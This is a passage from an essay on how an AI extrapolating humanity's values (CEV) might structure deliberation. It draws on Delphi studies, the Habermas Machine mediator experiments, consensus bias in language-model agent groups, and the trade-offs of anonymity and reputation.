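A designer also has to decide whose views each person encounters. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) let people revise factual estimates after seeing other people's. The estimates became more alike and people grew more confident, but the group became no more accurate. The narrower range could also leave the truth near its edge or outside it, which would be a serious fault in a CEV.

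Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that the effect of seeing other people's estimates depends on the shape of the network. When each person could see the estimates of a few others, and everyone saw the same number, the group's average became more accurate. People who began closer to the truth tended to revise their answers less, so they pulled the others towards it. When one person was at the centre, where everyone could see their estimate, the group moved towards that estimate whether or not it was accurate.

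This supports giving everyone equal visibility, at least on questions of fact. On moral questions, the people who revise least may be stubborn rather than right. Suppose that Ana and Ben think humanity should leave none of the galaxies alone, while an anonymous Chloe says 90% and never changes her mind. In each round, Ana and Ben average all three answers equally:

round 1: (0 + 0 + 90) / 3 = 30

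round 2: (30 + 30 + 90) / 3 = 50

round 3: (50 + 50 + 90) / 3 = 63

They end up at 90, although nobody admires Chloe or knows she exists. So a procedure that hid rank would still need to stop people from gaining influence by refusing to listen. It could ask Ana and Ben to respond only to reasons, not to the numbers, but this would remove the part of Delphi with the best evidence behind it.

### A mediator that meets everyone privately

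In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) went further and kept the participants apart. They built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher, and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain.

In a typical session, five people each spend five minutes writing a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and privately criticize the winner. The system uses their criticisms to write revised statements, which the participants then rank.

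In 75 groups, Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with a human mediator, a member of the public with some training and the promise of a bonus. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Their positions also moved closer together, and in one set of groups, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. In a comparison group, people rated each other's written opinions with no mediator, and agreement didn't change. But those people couldn't reply to one another, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine does better than open discussion.

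People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. The first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, equal to their share, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. Criticizing the first draft therefore helped people who disliked it get more of their view into the second. Yet more people moved towards the majority than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. A dissenter in a CEV would care more about this shift in opinion than about the weights, because the AI acts on what people come to want, not on how fairly a document describes them.

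In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, separate groups considered the same nine questions. On five of them, opinions showed some sign of shifting in the same direction across the groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. The participants never met, so personal charm can't explain the shifts. Good arguments might, and so might assumptions that most British people share or a slant in the language model. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between slanted statements and changes of opinion, but the assembly was small enough that they could have missed a modest slant.

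Critics have since questioned whether the participants deliberated at all. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) calls the result "underdetermined", because people may have reasoned their way to common ground or the machine may have found wording that nobody minded. Ana, Ben and Chloe could all endorse the statement that humanity should treat the galaxies with respect, while disagreeing about 90% of the galaxies. Agreeable wording can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers recorded people's own positions separately, and those also moved. But they recorded them straight after the session, and participants reported no change of view in 60% of the rounds.

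Another objection, by Volpe, appears in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Volpe argues that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because Habermas didn't think consensus should be the goal. If a mediator selects whatever produces agreement, the agreement isn't good evidence of coherence for a CEV.

Later work has also considered how to involve more people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a follow-up paper, outlines a hypothetical process that would divide 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then repeat this among groups of tables. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, whereas a single statement for all 1,000 might be too bland to be informative. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf,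 because participants otherwise have to keep reading and writing as the discussion changes. However, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which participants, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join deliberation that an AI facilitated.

### Groups made of language models

An extrapolation would simulate its discussions, so its model would have to predict how a group would behave. Today's language models are nothing like idealized people, but experiments with them show two ways a simulated group can go wrong.

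Ashery and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents repeatedly meet in pairs and choose a name from a list, with a reward if both chose the same one. Populations settled on a shared name without any leader. Some names won more often than others, even where the agents showed no preference when tested individually. So even if a designer hid everyone's rank and found no bias in any modelled person, the group could still develop a bias through interaction.

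The other problem is that language-model groups can agree more than human groups do. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used language models to replay 100 human group discussions of the Wason card problem. Each agent began with the answer that one real participant had given before the discussion. In one comparison, the share of groups reaching full consensus was 34 percentage points higher among the agents than among the humans, and 44 points higher when the agents used a reasoning mode. About a fifth of the people never posted, while the agents almost always did, but the gap in consensus was nearly the same when Shao compared groups with similar participation.

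Consensus in the simulated groups also wasn't a reliable sign that they were right. If an AI's model of humanity had the same fault, the AI would find coherence where real people would have kept disagreeing. Shao studied one task, and a system able to extrapolate humanity would presumably be far better at predicting people. But the gap was larger in reasoning mode, which suggests that making the modelled people think harder wouldn't necessarily correct the fault.

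### What people lose when they can't see who is speaking

A model that predicted people accurately could hide their identities completely, and it would then also hide who deserves to be heard. Suppose three people vote on a question that has a right answer. One of them is right 80% of the time and the others 60%. If they vote as equals, the majority is right 74% of the time:

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.744

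They would do better to follow the best of the three, but only if they could identify her. Following the person with the highest reputation beats the vote only if that person is the best of the three more than 72% of the time. Nobody knows whether reputation is that reliable for moral teachers.

Asking people to rate themselves is a poor substitute. In Dalkey's 1969 experiments, people who rated themselves more competent were no more accurate than the whole group. His earlier paper reported a small but consistent advantage for more confident people, so self-ratings help a little at best.

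An AI could instead attach a verified record to each anonymous message. Ana might learn that the sender had been right on eight of ten checkable questions about galaxies, without learning the sender's name or popularity. This would keep the useful part of a reputation and remove the part that comes from having followers. On moral questions, the AI would have to replace the score with a description, such as the sender's profession or how long she has thought about the problem.

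Listeners sometimes need a description of the sender to judge a message. The official who receives the message about burial may dismiss the sender as a troublemaker unless he knows she belongs to the religion. But every label that helps a listener judge a message could also become a mark of rank. "Has studied ethics for forty years" might impress Ana even when the sender's argument is weak, just as military rank gave airmen influence over tasks that had little to do with being an officer.

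Without labels, people would have to judge the writing, and eloquent people would have an advantage. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns of a similar problem with the AI mediator, whose predictions may be less accurate for people who struggle to express their views, so that the result favours articulate people. The paper suggests an AI coach to help participants say what they mean. This might narrow the gap, but the coach could also influence them.

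A designer could go further and have the AI rewrite every message in the same plain prose, much as Delphi organizers summarize the reasons people give. This would remove Chloe's charm, but it might also remove the vividness that someone like Denny needs to understand what a child's death from malaria means. Everyone would also be reading the AI's wording, so a small slant in its summaries would reach eight billion people. The designer could test for such a slant by running the extrapolation with several differently built summarizers, but they might all share it.

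If the discussion lasted for decades, rewriting messages to hide their authors would have to change the ideas as well as the style. People who kept receiving brilliant unsigned messages about the galaxies would start to recognize that they came from the same mind. The author would then have a reputation, followers and a high deference weight while remaining anonymous, just as readers admire the novelist Elena Ferrante without knowing who she is. The designer could prevent this by making people forget who had persuaded them of what, but then they could never learn whom to trust.

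Anonymity also suits debate much better than it suits growing up. The follow-up paper on the mediator concedes that people who never deal with each other directly may not develop trust, empathy or reciprocity. Much of what Yudkowsky hopes people would gain from one another comes through friendships and families, where everyone knows who is speaking. A designer could keep names in private life and remove them only when people discuss what humanity should do. Chloe's friends would probably still recognize her arguments, but strangers might not.
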